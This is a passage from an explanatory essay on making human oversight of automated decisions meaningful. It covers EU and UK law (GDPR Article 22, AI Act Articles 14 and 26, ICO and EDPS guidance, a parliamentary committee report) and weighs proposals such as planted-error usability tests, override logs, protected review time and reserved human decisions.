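Employers could spread the same paperwork more evenly between overrides and acceptances. Suppose a worker makes 100 decisions, overrides five and spends ten minutes explaining each override, or 50 minutes in total. Her employer could instead ask for five minutes of explanation on each override and on five randomly chosen acceptances, which also takes 50 minutes. An override would then take her five minutes of writing, and an acceptance would take about 16 seconds on average. The gap would be about half what it was, and she could no longer assume that nobody will ask why she agreed.

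Explanations help most when the people affected can act on them. Polish jobseekers would have gained little from better explanations because they had no right to appeal.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes on its own if they seriously affect people. The rule doesn't apply when a person has real influence over the decision, so an employer may be tempted to appoint someone who merely signs off on what the software decides. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation text, quotes European guidance that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement".

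The UK takes a similar approach. Under *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data-protection regulator, employers can either involve people meaningfully in a decision or automate it completely and apply a set of legal safeguards. In its audit guidance, *Human review*, the ICO expects reviewers to have suitable knowledge, experience, authority and independence. A Polish clerk whose manager had banned overrides would clearly not have the required authority.

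These rules ask whether a person really took part in a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the design of the system. It covers high-risk systems, which include, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, certain uses in employment, education and access to essential public services. Providers must design such systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, as the text in INNOQ's *Article 14* puts it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the parts on intervention. As appropriate to the case, the people in charge must be able to:

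- decide not to use the system in a particular situation
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The phrase "in a safe state" matters for the robots discussed earlier, which can hurt somebody by freezing in place. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, as the legal site activeMind.legal shows. But awareness is the Act's only remedy here, and many of the radiologists and physicians in the earlier experiments would have needed more.

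Article 14 puts the main duty on the provider, who can build an override but can't make managers let staff use it. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. A ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with that duty, but a caseload that leaves no time for them might be easier to defend because staff would still have formal authority.

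None of this applies yet to high-risk systems. In 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as in employment and public services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, so the standards could determine how much testing "effectively" requires. By October 2026, the EU had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

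### What the EDPS and the UK committee add

The EDPS sets a more demanding standard than Article 14. It considers oversight effective only if human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. By that definition, the 90% of bail judges who did worse than the algorithm did not provide effective oversight, although they had full authority and used it.

Much of the analysis lists mistaken assumptions that organisations make. They assume that a system will hand difficult cases to a person, though it may be unable to recognise them. They assume that staff know when to intervene, have the authority to do so and have controls that work in time. They also assume that explanations help, but the EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong advice with simple, easily understood explanations made their choices significantly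 less accurate.

The most important assumption may be that human oversight can make up for a faulty system. If an organisation expects staff to catch errors, it has less reason to test the software before using it. The staff then face more errors than anyone planned for, many of them subtle.

The EDPS's examples don't all fit the assumptions they illustrate. It attributes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to over-reliance on automation and says that pilots hesitated or struggled to override it. The crew of flight 302 chose the right switches quickly but then couldn't turn the trim wheel, so their case is better evidence against the assumption that a control will work when somebody needs it. Another example is the UK's 2020 exam-grading scandal, where the problem was that the external advisory group had no formal authority to change how the algorithm was applied.

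In Britain, Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that having a human in the loop is not enough to make their involvement meaningful. The committee says the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The Polish clerks show why permission matters, since a well-informed, independent clerk could still work for a manager who had banned overrides.

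The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm. Those organisations can then pass the blame on to their staff. The committee wants an AI Bill, a new regulator and duties of care for everyone in the supply chain. It also wants high-risk systems to be approved before use, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. These recommendations are not law. The government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee.

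| | Must a control exist? | Must staff be able to use it? | Must anyone show that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Yes | Yes, in general terms | It sets no test or pass mark |
| EDPS analysis | Yes | Yes, including time, training and freedom from reprisals | Yes, through regular external audits, but the analysis isn't binding |
| UK committee | It focuses on the reviewer | Yes, with enough information and independence | Prior approval could require it, if the government adopts the idea |

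Green's review of 41 government policies found that they often assume people can provide oversight that the evidence suggests they can't, as Crick notes. A requirement to show that oversight works would test that assumption in each workplace.

### Four proposals and their problems

**Usability tests.** Before a system goes into use, ordinary staff could work a normal shift with it while testers add some wrong recommendations and count how many the staff override. The test should include the supervisors and forms, because a quick override button is no help if staff must wait two days for consent to use it. Airports already do something similar with software that adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them, according to the EDPS.

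Many welfare decisions, however, have no right answer, unlike the question of whether a suitcase contains a weapon, so testers would have to use clear errors, which are also the easiest to catch. They should use invented or closed cases so that nobody loses a benefit to a planted mistake. The test also has to be fairly large. If staff catch 10 of 20 errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%, while catching 50 of 100 narrows the range to about 40% to 60%.

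Managers may also behave better while testers are present. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the people around a system as well as on the system's design. A single test before launch can't measure how a supervisor will react to the tenth override in a busy month, so auditors would need to repeat the test.

An employer could log every override, every doubt and every request a supervisor refused, and let an outside auditor see the records. This would have exposed the Polish bans quickly, since some offices would have logged no overrides.

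Staff may stop overriding if they think the log will be used to discipline them. Publishing figures for each office instead of each worker would reduce that fear, but it would hide individual differences. Among the bail judges, one in ten did better than the algorithm, and a combined figure would not show which ones. One compromise is to give individual records only to the auditor and ban their use in performance reviews. Regulators should also avoid setting a minimum override rate, because managers could meet it by having staff change decisions that don't matter.

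**Protected time.** The caseworker with 36 cases could not make any overrides. If her employer cut her caseload to 31, she would have 78 spare minutes, enough for three overrides. But five people a day would have to wait or see somebody else. That is a serious objection for an employer that bought the software to shorten the queue, and waiting may harm the people in it.

Time also helps little when staff have no information that the system lacks. It would be better spent on cases where they do, or where a mistake would be hard to reverse. The EDPS suggests more scrutiny of cases that are high-risk or where the system's confidence is low. But a system can be wrong even when its confidence is high, so some of the time should go to cases chosen at random.

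Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, propose designing processes that can't continue until people have made certain decisions. In their example, a research method for sorting texts into categories, an AI agent may suggest categories, but a person has to accept, change or reject them. People must then discuss the finished set with colleagues or others who know the subject, and a separate agent can start applying the categories only after somebody has documented that discussion. Lehle and Kaesmayr argue that this makes human authority part of the process instead of leaving it dependent on somebody staying alert.

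They have not tested the idea on practitioners. One weakness is that the software can check that a person clicked "accept", but not that she thought about it. Users of coding agents approved 97% of permission prompts, which also stopped the agent until somebody answered. The discussion with colleagues is harder to fake, because other people have to take part.

The AI Act already reserves one decision in a similar way. With some exceptions, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer misses 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 64%. This modest improvement shrinks if the same misleading photograph fools them both.

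Reserving a decision for people also does harm if they make worse decisions than the system would. An insurer could let software approve care automatically but require a clinician to make every decision to end it, because mistakenly ending care can send home a patient who can't yet walk, which is worse than losing money on a mistaken approval. To keep the clinician from simply signing off on the software's estimate, the insurer could have her examine the patient's records and decide before she sees it. The insurer's strongest objection would probably be that the software then saves her no time.
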